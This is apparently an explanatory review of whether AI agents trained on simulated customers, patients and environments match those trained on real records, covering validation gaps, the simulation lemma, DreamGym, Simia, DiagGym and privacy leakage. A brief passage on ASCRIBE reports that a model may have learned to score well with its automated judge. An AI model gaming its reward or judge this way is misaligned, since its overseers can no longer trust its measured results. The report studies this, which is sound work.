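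The simulation was inaccurate on individual tasks even where it got the average right. Americans succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where simulated customers never did, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where simulated customers succeeded in three of five runs. Chance explains part of the first result. A task with a true success rate of 15% will fail five times in a row 44% of the time (0.85⁵), so simulated customers can fail every run of it even if they are realistic. But this kind of chance doesn't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups did the same tasks.

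The causes of failure differed too. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone, for example because of a misunderstanding, for 62.2% of the failures with people but only 40.0% of those with simulated customers. An agent that trains on simulated customers will therefore get less practice at helping confused ones.

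Simulated users resemble real ones in some ways, at least outside customer service. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones, all about planning trips, meals, gifts or study. People more often built up a plan step by step, while the simulated users tended to ask for all of it at once, except when planning gifts. But the two groups were similar in whether they explored many options or pursued one in depth, and in how useful their conversations were.

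### Simulated patients who never get better

Simulated records can differ from real ones in the same way. Synthea is a free program that generates complete medical histories from public statistics and treatment guidelines. Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, took a simulated population of 1.2 million Massachusetts residents and calculated four measures that regulators and insurers use to judge the quality of care:

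| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had recommended screening for bowel cancer | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Died within 30 days of admission for worsening chronic lung disease | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Had complications after a hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Brought high blood pressure under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

The abstract gives the screening figure as 63%. None of the 241,311 simulated patients with high blood pressure got it under control. There were only 207 simulated joint replacements, and none led to complications, but at the real rate about six would have, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.2%. The death figure for the lung disease depends partly on definitions. Counting every admission of a patient with the disease raises it to around 5%, which is still too low.

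Synthea matched the state's population well on age and sex because its makers had calibrated it to the census. But 62.6% of its adults were obese, compared with 23.3% in reality. Chen, Chun and colleagues suspect that patients who became obese in the program stayed obese, just as those with high blood pressure never recovered. They also point out that Synthea follows treatment guidelines, whereas doctors and patients often don't, which is why quality measures exist.

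An agent that learned from these records might conclude that blood-pressure treatment never works and that joint replacements never go wrong. The study is from 2019, and Synthea may have improved since. However, *Synthetic data in health care*, a 2023 review, found that there was still no standard way to validate synthetic health data.

Synthetic records derived directly from real ones seem to do better. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* repeated five medical studies on such data, and according to the review, the results were generally close to those from the original patients. But like DiagGym and SynthAML, synthetic records of this kind require access to the original records.

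### The test that nobody ordered

Real records can also mislead an agent when developers turn them into a simulator. *ClinVerse* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hospital built from 150,000 real cases. Other simulators often answer "unavailable" or "normal" when an agent asks for a test that is missing from the record, and *ClinVerse* argues that this gives the agent a shortcut.

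To see how, suppose that 10% of patients with a certain kind of headache have bleeding in the brain, and that the hospital's doctors scanned 95% of those patients and 30% of the others. An agent asks for a scan and the simulator answers "unavailable". The chance of bleeding is now

0.10 × 0.05 / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.70) = 0.8%

The agent has almost ruled out bleeding without seeing a scan, because the missing result shows that the doctors weren't worried. In a real hospital, the agent would choose tests before anyone else had decided, so it wouldn't have this clue. Answering "normal" when a result is missing has the further problem that the answer will sometimes be false.

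The argument is convincing, but ClinVerse's main experiments don't compare agents trained with and without the shortcut, so the size of the shortcut's effect is unknown. ClinVerse avoids the shortcut by using a small model to predict the missing results. This model identified 76.9% of abnormal results, compared with 69.0% for the best of four general-purpose models, so it missed nearly a quarter of them. As with DiagGym, researchers can check these predictions only for tests that doctors ordered.

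A simulated patient can also reveal too much. Chen, Chen and colleagues gave one language model the whole record and tried to extract information that a patient shouldn't give. The model disclosed information about tests 87.0% of the time. Hiding most of the record from the model and checking each reply before sending it reduced this to 13.5%. ClinVerse also uses invented data, relying on Synthea to fill in the medical and social background that hospital records often lack.

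### How small errors add up

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far an agent's expected score in a simulator can be from its expected score in reality. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the standard version:

|V̂ − V| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ × ε_P × V_max / (2(1 − γ))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the total score that an agent with fixed behaviour can expect in reality, and V̂ is the total it can expect in the simulator.
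- ε_R is the simulator's largest error in the reward for any single step.
- ε_P is its largest error in transitions, meaning the probabilities of what happens next. For each situation and action, add up the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of every possible outcome. ε_P is the largest of these sums.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A point that the agent earns one step later counts only γ times as much.
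- V_max is the most the agent could earn in total. It equals R_max / (1 − γ), where R_max is the most it could earn in one step.

1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to about 20 steps. Suppose that 30% of real callers answer "yes" to a question about chest pain and 31% of simulated callers do. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" are each off by 0.01, so the total error is 0.02. If no other transition has a larger error, the rewards are exact, and the agent can earn up to 1 point per step, then V_max is 20 and the limit is 0.95 × 0.02 × 20/(2 × 0.05) = 3.8 points. An error of one percentage point at each step can shift the total reward by up to 19% of the maximum.

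Because V_max also contains 1/(1 − γ), the effect of transition errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, while the effect of reward errors grows only in proportion to it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward errors are less severe. This holds if the errors at each step are of similar size, but a judge's score can be wrong by 4 points out of 10 in a single call if the judge accepts a false statement as true.

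For the clinic, where each call gets one score at the end, there is a simpler calculation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) has a version of the lemma that starts from the difference between whole trajectories. Suppose that each turn has a 1% chance of an unrealistic reply, whatever happened earlier. The share of calls with at least one such reply is then

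1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of turns. This gives 18% of 20-turn calls and 45% of 60-turn calls. The remaining calls go as they would in reality, so on a scale from 0 to 10 the average score can be wrong by at most 1.8 points for the shorter calls and 4.5 for the longer ones.

These are worst cases, and most odd replies will do much less damage. With the same transition error and 200 steps, the standard lemma's bound on the score error is almost twice the maximum possible. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tighter bound that remains useful when errors are large or tasks are long.

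The damage also depends on whether the conversation can recover. In *On Training in Imagination* (2026), a version of the lemma for deterministic worlds multiplies the transition error by a factor that includes 1/(1 − γL), where L is the factor by which a small difference in the situation can grow by the next step, including the effect of the agent's reaction. With γ = 0.95, 1/(1 − γL) is 1.9 if differences halve at every step and 20 if they persist. If a simulated caller gives a strange answer about his breakfast, the next question brings the call back on course, but if he wrongly denies having chest pain, the rest of the call may be about indigestion.

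The lemma also uses the largest error rather than the average, so a simulator that is accurate for nearly all callers but wrong about women with heart attacks has a large ε_P. The clinic's developer can't calculate ε_P, because that would require the real probabilities.

### Why training favours the simulator's errors

The lemma applies to an agent whose behaviour is fixed, but training compares many behaviours and reinforces whichever scores best. Some will score well because the simulator overestimates them. Suppose there are ten ways of handling a call, each truly worth 6 points, and the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 7.5 points, and training will favour that option even though it is no better than the others.

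Systematic errors are worse because they can make training favour the wrong agent. Suppose simulated callers never hang up, while 2% of the real callers still on the line hang up after each question, and a call scores 0 if the caller hangs up. In the simulator, an agent that asks 5 questions gets 8 points and one that asks 20 gets 9.5, so training favours the second. But 90% of real callers would stay for 5 questions and only 67% for 20, so the first agent would average 7.2 points with them and the second 6.3.

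The lemma also limits this loss. Let B be the largest possible error for any agent. The agent that is best in reality scores at most B lower in the simulator. The agent that training chooses scores at least as high as that agent in the simulator, but could score B lower in reality than it did there. The chosen agent can therefore be up to 2B worse in reality than the best one, which is 3.6 points in the clinic's 20-turn calls.

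Filtering has a similar effect, even if the agent doesn't learn while the simulator is running. Suppose the simulated caller accidentally gives away the answer in 5% of calls, and the agent gets all of these right but only 20% of the others. If the filter keeps every call the agent got right and discards the rest, the share with a giveaway rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or about 21%. The model then learns from many calls in which it didn't have to work out the answer.

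*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma for simulators that learn from records, as DiagGym does. This version has two sources of error: the simulator's inaccuracy on its own data, and the difference between the agent's behaviour and that of whoever produced the data. The difference in behaviour can grow as training changes the agent, even though the simulator stays the same.

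It can be hard to tell from an agent's results in a simulator whether it has learned a skill that would work outside it. Chen, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model in the ClinVerse simulator. Its rate of correct specific diagnoses rose from 7.8% to 16.6%, while the share of the simulated patients' hidden information that it collected fell from 14.3% to 6.7%. It also found more of the abnormal test results, so it may have learned to order useful tests instead of asking unnecessary questions, or it may have learned some regularity of ClinVerse's cases that would be useless with real patients.

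### Using several simulators

Roboticists often vary a simulator's friction, weights and lighting at random, hoping that an agent that copes with all the variations will also cope with reality. A developer could similarly vary the simulated callers by using several language models to play them.

Using several simulators would at least show when a result depends on one of them. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, the agent's success rate on all 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. But mixing simulators reduces errors only when they partly offset each other. Most of the general-purpose models that Zhou and colleagues tested made the agent look too successful, so a mix of them would still produce customers who are too easy to serve on average.

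A second simulator can also test what an agent learned in the first. Chen, Chen and colleagues adapted a larger model in ClinVerse with six methods, most of which gave it notes from past cases, then tested it in another simulated hospital. Its diagnoses improved with all six methods, which suggests that it learned more than ClinVerse's quirks. However, an automated judge rated its consultations lower with four of the six. Both hospitals use language models to play patients, so they may share errors.

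### Making simulated people more difficult

If simulated customers are too easy, an obvious remedy is to tell them to be harder. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors:

| Measure | People | Usual instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
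| Messages with a polite word | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages changing the request | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Average gap in the agent's success (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Overall index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customer became less polite and revealed less at the start, as intended. But it was uncertain twice as often as people, and it showed less emotion even though it was instructed to show frustration. Overall it resembled people less than before, and the agent's success rates were further from the real ones. Only one set of instructions was tested, on one model, so better instructions might still work.

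Two other papers suggest reasons for the failure. *RealUserSim* found that language models exaggerate the behaviour they are instructed to show, some much more than others. *The Illusion of Intervention* argues that changing one condition in a simulated experiment can also change other traits of the simulated people. For example, a model told to play an impatient customer may also make the customer younger or less knowledgeable.

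Instructions can also narrow the gap for one group and widen it for another. When Seshadri and colleagues limited the simulated customers' politeness, the average gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but grew by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer an Indian name and city brought the results 7.9 points closer to those of Indian participants, but doing the same for Kenya widened the gap by 8.6 points.

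Difficult simulated people can still be useful in training. Flight simulators have far more engine failures than real flights, and pilots benefit from the practice. Similarly, a simulated caller who denies his chest pain three times can teach the agent to keep asking, even if few real callers are so stubborn. But the developer can't use the agent's success with such callers to predict its success at the clinic.

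### Matching published totals

The clinic could do as the Spanish bank did for BankSim and publish a few summary statistics, such as the share of callers who hang up or the average number of words in an answer. The developer could then adjust the simulated callers until their statistics match the clinic's.

Synthea was accurate on age and sex, for which its makers had used real figures, but badly wrong on recovery and complications. A simulator can also match totals and get the combinations behind them wrong. Suppose the clinic reports that half of its heart attack callers are women and that 40% of all these callers, men and women together, complain mainly of exhaustion. A simulator can match both numbers and still assign exhaustion equally to men and women, when in reality most of the callers with that complaint are women.

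Matching success rates isn't enough either. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent's success with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer differed from its success with people by an average of 8.1 points, the same as the gap between two batches of people. But the model's overall index was only 60.3, because it behaved so differently from people. An agent might succeed equally often with both kinds of customer while needing different skills for each.

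### Adding a little real data

Real conversations could supply what instructions and totals leave out. *RealUserSim* extracts 7,275 behaviour profiles from more than 14,000 real conversations between people and chatbots and uses them to guide simulated users. This should give a wider range of styles than a developer would invent, but people typing to a chatbot may not behave like people telephoning a clinic with chest pain.

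Training a simulator to sound human doesn't guarantee that it simulates people well. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other researchers had fine-tuned to simulate users or behave like humans, and these scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, apparently because the models were poor at following their role. One sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. None had been trained on conversations from this benchmark, so a simulator trained on the right kind of caller might still work. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a separate set to test it.

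The clinic's developer could get such conversations without any restricted records by hiring people to play callers from the case cards, as Zhou and colleagues did for customers. The hired callers would mumble, misunderstand and give short answers without anyone telling them to. But they wouldn't be frightened or in pain, and they would know from the card that the case was a heart attack.

Recordings from callers who consent would be better, but a small sample would reveal little about rare cases. If 5% of callers hang up early, a random sample of 500 calls would estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points. The same 500 calls would include only about five emergencies, and perhaps no women with heart attacks.

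## Has training on simulated data matched training on real data?

An agent might learn its job well from an imperfect simulator. To find out, researchers would have to train one agent on real records and another on simulated trajectories, then compare them on real cases.

### A fair comparison

At the clinic, a researcher with access to the 50,000 recorded calls would set some aside for testing. She would train one copy of a language model on the remaining recordings and another on simulated calls that passed the filter, using the same amount of computing for each. Nobody could use the recordings to write the case cards or adjust the simulated callers, because then the second copy would depend on the records too. She would then test both copies and the original model on the calls she had set aside.

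A simple way to express the result is the share of the records' benefit that simulation recovers:

(S − U) / (R − U)

The share of the real-data gain that simulation recovers is (S − U) / (R − U), where U is the untrained model's score, R is the score after training on real records, and S is the score after training on simulated ones. If the untrained model gets 60% of calls right, and training raises that to 80% with real records and 76% with simulated ones, simulation recovers 16 of the 20 points, or 80%. *Patient-Zero* (2025), which simulates patients without real patient data, treats the score of a model trained on real clinical records as the ceiling. But the share can exceed 100%, for example if the simulator offers far more practice than the records do.

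The researcher also has to decide how many calls each copy gets. Giving both 45,000 would show whether a simulated call is as useful for training as a real one. But simulated calls are cheap to produce, so a developer may care more about whether a million of them can train a model as well as 45,000 recordings.

The test also has to be large enough. A random sample of 5,000 calls contains about 50 emergencies. On average, an agent that misses 5% of emergencies would miss two or three of these, and one that misses 10% would miss five. That difference could easily be chance. A study that finds no significant difference between training on real and simulated data may therefore have been too small to detect one.

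Many studies only show that the trained agent beats the untrained model, which is weaker evidence because an untrained model can fail for reasons that almost any training would fix. Qiu and colleagues, who built DiagGym, a simulator of hospital test results, first fine-tuned their models on 1,000 hand-picked cases, mainly to teach them the format. This alone raised the smallest model's diagnostic accuracy from 16.93% to 36.13%, and the average number of turns before it stopped rose from about two to about eight. A larger model from the same family gained only half a percentage point in accuracy.

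Beating the untrained model also doesn't show that training on simulated data works as well as training on real records. Physicians preferred ResidencyRL's trained agent to the untrained one, but training on real consultations might have produced a better agent.

### DreamGym's learned simulator

In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare training in a simulator with training in the environment it imitates. Their system, DreamGym, was developed largely at Meta. They used three tests: WebShop, an imitation shop with 1.18 million real products; ALFWorld, a set of household tasks such as heating something and putting it away; and WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites.

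DreamGym's simulator is a language model that generates the environment's responses to the agent. For example, when the agent searches for a product, the simulator receives the task, everything that has happened so far and some similar steps from earlier attempts. It first writes what the search should lead to, then writes the next page as a list of its contents, without the web code. It also gives the reward, which is 1 at the end of a successful attempt and 0 otherwise.

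To train the simulator, Chen, Zhao and colleagues collected recorded attempts and had a stronger language model explain why each action led to the page that followed. They then fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to produce both the explanation and the next page.

The simulator also invents new tasks by varying those that the agent finds difficult but possible. It measures this by how much the scores r of n attempts at a task vary around their average r̄:

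V = (1/n) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)²

V reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the agent succeeds in four of eight attempts, and is 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. Without the new tasks, success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%.

The main experiment trained three small models with two methods of reinforcement learning, GRPO and an older one called PPO. The table averages the success rates. The first column gives the results of supervised fine-tuning, which Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran once per model:

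| Test | Imitating 20,000 recorded steps | Practising for 80,000 real steps | DreamGym alone | DreamGym, then 5,000 real steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 33.3% | 64.2% | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| ALFWorld | 67.2% | 69.5% | 63.9% | 70.9% |
| WebArena-Lite | 6.3% | 6.4% | 11.8% | 12.2% |

"Real" here means the original test environment, so the real steps on WebShop took place in an imitation shop. An attempt often has about ten steps, so 80,000 steps are around 8,000 attempts.

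Chen, Zhao and colleagues describe training with DreamGym as on par with training in the actual WebShop and ALFWorld environments. This is fair for WebShop, where DreamGym did better in two of the six pairings of model and method and worse in four. On ALFWorld, it did worse in all six, by 2.1 to 8.8 points.

DreamGym did better in all six pairings on WebArena-Lite, but its competitor had a handicap. The researchers could run only four sessions of the real environment at once, some attempts failed to run properly, and the environment judged some tasks wrongly. The average advantage of 5.4 points also amounts to only about nine tasks. (The paper's text puts DreamGym's success rates there above 30%, but its own table gives 9.1% to 14.5%.)

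A little real practice after training in DreamGym helped agents a lot on WebShop and ALFWorld. With 5,000 real steps, they beat agents trained on 80,000 real steps in nine of the 12 pairings. No agent trained on 5,000 real steps alone, so the experiment can't show exactly how much DreamGym contributed. But agents would presumably have learned less from 5,000 real steps than from 80,000, so the simulated practice probably made a large difference.

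The paper lists DreamGym's use of real data as zero, but that figure excludes the recorded attempts used to train its simulator, which numbered 3,600 for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena-Lite. At ten steps each, these come to between 36,000 and 52,000 steps per benchmark, roughly half of the 80,000 that the competing agents used.

The clinic has a fixed collection of recordings and can't let an untrained agent practise on thousands of real callers, so the comparison closest to its situation is between imitating recorded steps and practising in a simulator that has learned from recordings. DreamGym did much better than imitation on WebShop and WebArena-Lite, and slightly worse on ALFWorld. These results give record owners a good reason to consider building a simulator from their records.

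### Which errors matter in theory?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also argue that a simulator doesn't have to copy reality closely. It needs to give correct rewards and realistic consequences, but it can leave out details such as a page's layout. They support this with a theorem about an agent that changes its behaviour slightly after practising in the simulator:

real gain ≥ simulated gain − penalty for change − 2 × (ε_R / (1 − γ) + 2γ × R_max × ε_P / (1 − γ)²)

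The symbols are the same as in the simulation lemma, except that ε_P is now half the sum of the differences in probability. The simulated gain estimates how much the new behaviour improves the score in the simulator, and the penalty grows with the size of the change. The factor of 2 is there because the simulator might overrate the new behaviour and underrate the old one.

If the simulated gain is larger than everything subtracted from it, the agent is certain to improve in reality too. But this condition is very hard to meet. Take the earlier example, where 31% of simulated callers and 30% of real ones report chest pain. Now ε_P is 0.01, and with γ = 0.95, at most 1 point per step and exact rewards, the last term is

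2 × (2 × 0.95 × 0.01 / 0.0025) = 15.2 points

An agent can earn at most 20 points in total. It would have to gain more than 15 points in the simulator, even before counting the penalty for change, to guarantee any gain in reality. An agent may still improve without this guarantee, as DreamGym's agents did, but the evidence for that improvement comes from the experiment, not the theorem.

The theorem supports leaving out irrelevant details, since a missing banner affects neither the reward nor what happens next. However, it compares the simulator with reality only after reducing both to the same kind of text. If the clinic's simulator worked with transcripts, it could have no error by this measure and still leave out the breathlessness in a caller's voice.

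Chen, Zhao and colleagues write that both errors can be very small in practice, but they didn't measure either one. Instead, they had GPT-4o rate 100 trajectories from 0 to 2 for qualities such as consistency and factual accuracy. ε_P could be large even if the average ratings were good.

### Simia and its simulated test

DreamGym's simulator learned from thousands of recorded attempts. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) tried to use fewer examples and no special training of the simulator. Their system, Simia, gives a large language model the tool descriptions, the company's rules and one example trajectory. The model then writes an entire new trajectory, including the customer's messages, the agent's actions and the tools' outputs. If the agent looks up a customer who isn't in the example, the model makes up an address and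 a date of birth. Ordinary code then repairs formatting errors and discards trajectories that use nonexistent tools.

In this way, Li and colleagues turned about 5,000 examples of airline and retail service into 90,000 trajectories. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on these trajectories and tested it on τ²-Bench (the TAU-2 suite). The model succeeded on 49.3% of tasks on average, compared with 35.7% when trained on only the original examples and 23.8% with no additional training.

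Simia had far more data in that comparison, so Li and colleagues also compared sets of equal size. They report that the simulated trajectories did about as well as the originals on office work and on AgentBench, a mixed set of computer tasks, and better on τ²-Bench. Even with the full simulated set, the advantage on AgentBench was small for some models. Qwen3-8B averaged 42.6 after training on 15,000 simulated trajectories and 40.6 after training on the 668 originals.

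But τ²-Bench is itself a simulation, with GPT-4.1 playing the customer in these tests, and most of the original examples also came from simulated conversations. The τ²-Bench result therefore shows that one kind of simulated data can replace another to prepare an agent for a simulated test. An agent can do well with simulated customers and worse with people, as the study with 451 participants found for an earlier version of this test.

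It is also hard to tell why Simia's trajectories worked so well. The large models that wrote them, GPT-5 and o4-mini, are much better at these tasks than the small models that learned from them. The small models may have benefited mainly from imitating a better agent, and less from the realism of the simulated tools. A fairer comparison would have the same agent act in the real and simulated environments.

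Li and colleagues did something closer to this with reinforcement learning on OfficeBench, a set of tasks that involve programs such as spreadsheets, calendars and email. The same model, after the same fine-tuning on simulated trajectories, practised either in the original software or in a simulation of it by o4-mini, and then took its test in the original software:

| Practice environment | Tasks with two programs | Tasks with three programs |
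|---|---|---|
| None after fine-tuning | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Original software | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Simulated software | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulated software did better, though perhaps not by much. The published percentages for two programs are consistent with a test of 51 tasks, so the difference there may be only two tasks.

Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave better feedback. When an agent made a scheduling mistake, the original software returned a short, fixed error message, while the simulator returned an explanation that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. If this is the reason, the simulator helped because it was less realistic. The clinic could do the same by having its simulated appointment system explain every refused booking, but the agent would still need to practise with the short messages it will receive in real use.

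### DiagAgent on real cases

Qiu and colleagues trained an agent called DiagAgent in DiagGym for use in medicine, where records are restricted. It made the right diagnosis in 87.87% of 750 real cases from the MIMIC-IV hospital records.

However, in these cases DiagAgent received the results of the tests in the reference list drawn from the hospital's record and only had to name the disease. In a separate part of the evaluation, it saw the results up to a certain point and had to suggest the next test. 68.49% of its suggestions were among the tests the hospital went on to do.

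DiagAgent's accuracy fell to 62.63% when it handled whole consultations, deciding which tests to order and when to stop. DiagGym supplied the test results because the real records have none for tests that nobody performed.

Part of the fall probably comes from missing evidence, since DiagAgent ordered only about half of the tests on the reference list. Unrealistic results from DiagGym may also have misled it. DiagGym may instead have made the task too easy, because it has the correct diagnosis when it writes each result and might hint at it more than a real test would. These two figures don't show how DiagAgent would do if it ordered its own tests for real patients.

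Qiu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning in DiagGym with supervised fine-tuning on trajectories that a language model had assembled from the hospital's records. The figures are the share of correct diagnoses over whole consultations:

| Starting model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on trajectories from records | Reinforcement learning in DiagGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.93% | 45.33% | 61.47% |
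| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.60% | 47.07% | 53.33% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.93% | 47.60% | 62.67% |

Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, because results stopped improving after three passes through the data. This suggests that the model learns something from practice that it doesn't learn from imitation, such as how to continue after ordering a test the hospital's doctors never ordered.

But DiagGym supplied the medical test results in this comparison, and the agents in the last column had trained there. This gave them an advantage over the fine-tuned agents, which had never used it. The two versions of Qwen2.5-14B found almost the same share of the reference tests (50.52% after fine-tuning and 52.14% after reinforcement learning), but their diagnosis scores differed by 15 points. The reinforcement-learning version may have become better at interpreting results in general, or only at interpreting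 DiagGym's. Giving both versions real results and asking for a diagnosis would have helped to separate these explanations, but the comparison covered only whole consultations.

Even without that advantage, this would not compare simulated data with real data, because both methods used the records. The fine-tuned agents imitated trajectories made from the records, and the other agents trained in a simulator built from them.

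DiagAgent also did well on cases from other sources, which is some evidence that it learned more than one hospital's practices. When given the available results, it diagnosed 92.57% of these cases correctly, compared with 87.06% for GPT-4o. However, about a third of the cases were synthetic, and GPT-4o's score shows that a general model can do much of this task without DiagGym.

### Direct comparisons in medicine and banking

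Experiments on models that read or write documents have come closer to the ideal. These models don't have to choose what happens next, so a real document is enough to test them fully.

*Publicly Shareable Clinical Large Language Model* (2023) describes Asclepius, a language model trained on synthetic clinical notes. Its developers also trained versions on real notes and tested both kinds on real notes. GPT-4 and medical professionals judged the answers, and the developers concluded that synthetic notes "can serve as viable substitutes for real ones". Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024, *Asclepius-R*) released the version trained on real discharge summaries, so researchers with permission to use it can repeat the comparison.

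Asclepius is good evidence that synthetic text can teach a model to handle clinical documents. But it works from a finished note, so somebody has already questioned the patient and written down what matters. The clinic's agent would have to get that information from the caller.

*A Study of Generative Large Language Model for Medical Research and Healthcare* (2023) describes a model trained on 5 billion words of synthetic clinical text. On five clinical language tasks, it matched or outperformed a model of the same size trained on 90 billion words of real clinical text. The model that generated the synthetic text was itself trained on clinical text, so this result doesn't show that a developer could start without clinical records.

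In a more recent comparison from Thailand, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026, *ASCRIBE*) trained a small Google model to turn the transcript of a consultation into a doctor's note. They trained one version on 300 real consultations and another on 295 synthetic ones. To make the synthetic consultations, they had one language model play the doctor and another the patient, based on the notes from the real consultations and the order of topics in them.

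They tested both versions on 44 real consultations from another clinic. An automated judge measured how many of the relevant facts the note included and how many of its statements the transcript supported:

| Training method | Facts included, real data | Facts included, synthetic data | Statements supported, real data | Statements supported, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.6% | 49.1% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
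| Supervised fine-tuning, listing the facts first | 53.8% | 50.8% | 85.3% | 82.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, listing the facts first | 64.0% | 69.7% | 89.4% | 89.6% |

With the simplest method, the model included 49.1% of the facts after training on synthetic data and 50.6% after training on real data, up from 42.5% before training. Synthetic data therefore produced 81% of the improvement that real data did. But training on either kind of data made the notes less accurate, as the share of statements supported by the transcript fell below the untrained model's 87.7%.

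In reinforcement learning, synthetic data seems to have worked better than real data. But the two measures in the table were also part of the reward, so the model may have learned partly to get high scores from the judge. Overlap in wording with the physicians' own notes, which wasn't part of the reward, was lower with synthetic data (0.21 compared with 0.25). This doesn't prove that the notes were worse, because a good note can use different words. No physicians compared the finished notes, and with only 44 consultations, small differences could be due to chance.

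Combining real and synthetic data didn't reliably help. With supervised fine-tuning, the model trained on both included fewer facts than the one trained on real consultations alone. Kalavantavanich and colleagues suspect that the synthetic conversations lacked some of the hesitations and everyday expressions of real ones.

*CEHR-XGPT* (2025) generated artificial patient histories and used them to train simple statistical models. When tested on real patients, these models did about as well as models trained on real histories on two of four prediction tasks: hospital admission, and stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. Adding the artificial histories to the real ones slightly improved predictions on all four tasks.

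Results were less favourable for the banking dataset SynthAML. Models trained on it scored at most 64 on real alerts, compared with 76 for models trained on real data and 50 for guessing. Their 14-point improvement over guessing was only 54% of the 26-point improvement from training on real data.

Sometimes the alternative to simulated data is poorly suited public data rather than restricted records. *Backprompting* (2025) describes a filter that detects health advice in the output of language models. Its developers tested it on 5,000 real samples from a working system. The version trained only on synthetic examples made errors on 2.46% of the samples, compared with 3.88% for the version trained on public academic data. Such a comparison might be just as useful to a developer without access to records, although it can't show what the records would have added.

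Tests on real data are still unusual. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a survey, found that almost every study it covered also tested its models on synthetic data. It says that strong evidence from real-world tests is "still largely outstanding" for models trained entirely on synthetic communication.

### The evidence side by side

None of the studies described here carries out the full experiment with an agent in a restricted field. That would require one agent trained on restricted records and another trained on simulated trajectories made without them, with both handling whole tasks for real patients or customers. The agent studies test whole tasks only in simulated or specially built environments, while the comparisons on real records involve models that read, write or classify:

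| System | Training data | Compared with | Real test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGym | Practice in a simulator that learned from 3,600–5,200 recorded attempts | 80,000 steps of practice in the original environment | No, imitation shop, home and websites | Close on WebShop, worse on ALFWorld, better on WebArena-Lite |
| Simia, customer service | Trajectories written by a language model | The same number of original examples | No, a language model played the customer | Simulated data better |
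| Simia, office work | Practice in simulated software | Practice in the original software | Original software, but set tasks | 64.7% against 60.8% with two programs; 34.5% against 28.6% with three |
| DiagAgent, diagnosis only | Practice in DiagGym, which was built from records | Other language models | Mostly, with results already supplied | 87.87% on hospital cases; 92.57% on other cases, against 87.06% for GPT-4o |
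| DiagAgent, whole consultations | Practice in DiagGym | Fine-tuning on trajectories from records | No, DiagGym supplied the results | 62.67% against 47.60% for the largest model |
| Asclepius | Synthetic clinical notes | Real clinical notes | Yes | Developers judged synthetic notes a viable substitute |
| GatorTronS | 5 billion words of synthetic clinical text | 90 billion words of real clinical text | Five clinical language tasks | As good or better |
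| ASCRIBE | 295 synthetic consultations based on real notes | 300 real consultations | Yes, 44 consultations from another clinic | Slightly fewer facts with fine-tuning, more with reinforcement learning |
| CEHR-XGPT | Artificial patient histories | Real patient histories | Yes | About equal on two of four tasks |
| SynthAML | Artificial bank alerts modelled on real ones | Real bank alerts | Yes | 64 against 76, where guessing scores 50 |
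| Backprompting | Synthetic examples of health advice | Public academic data | Yes, 5,000 samples | 2.46% errors against 3.88% |

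## Are synthetic trajectories free of the restrictions on the records?

Several of the systems in these comparisons, including DiagGym and ASCRIBE, depended on real records. How freely a developer can use the synthetic data from such systems depends on how much information from those records it still contains.

Some simulators, such as AMLworld and ResidencyRL's simulated patients, use no personal records. Their builders never had a hospital's or bank's records, so the simulators can't reveal them. An invented patient may still share a name and age with a living person by coincidence, and a language model may repeat something personal from the web.

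A simulator that learned from records can reveal them. Case cards that the clinic's staff write from real calls can do the same, even though no model has trained on the calls. For example, a card about a 58-year-old gardener who mistakes his heart attack for indigestion may describe a real patient whom his neighbours would recognize.

### What a trained simulator can give away

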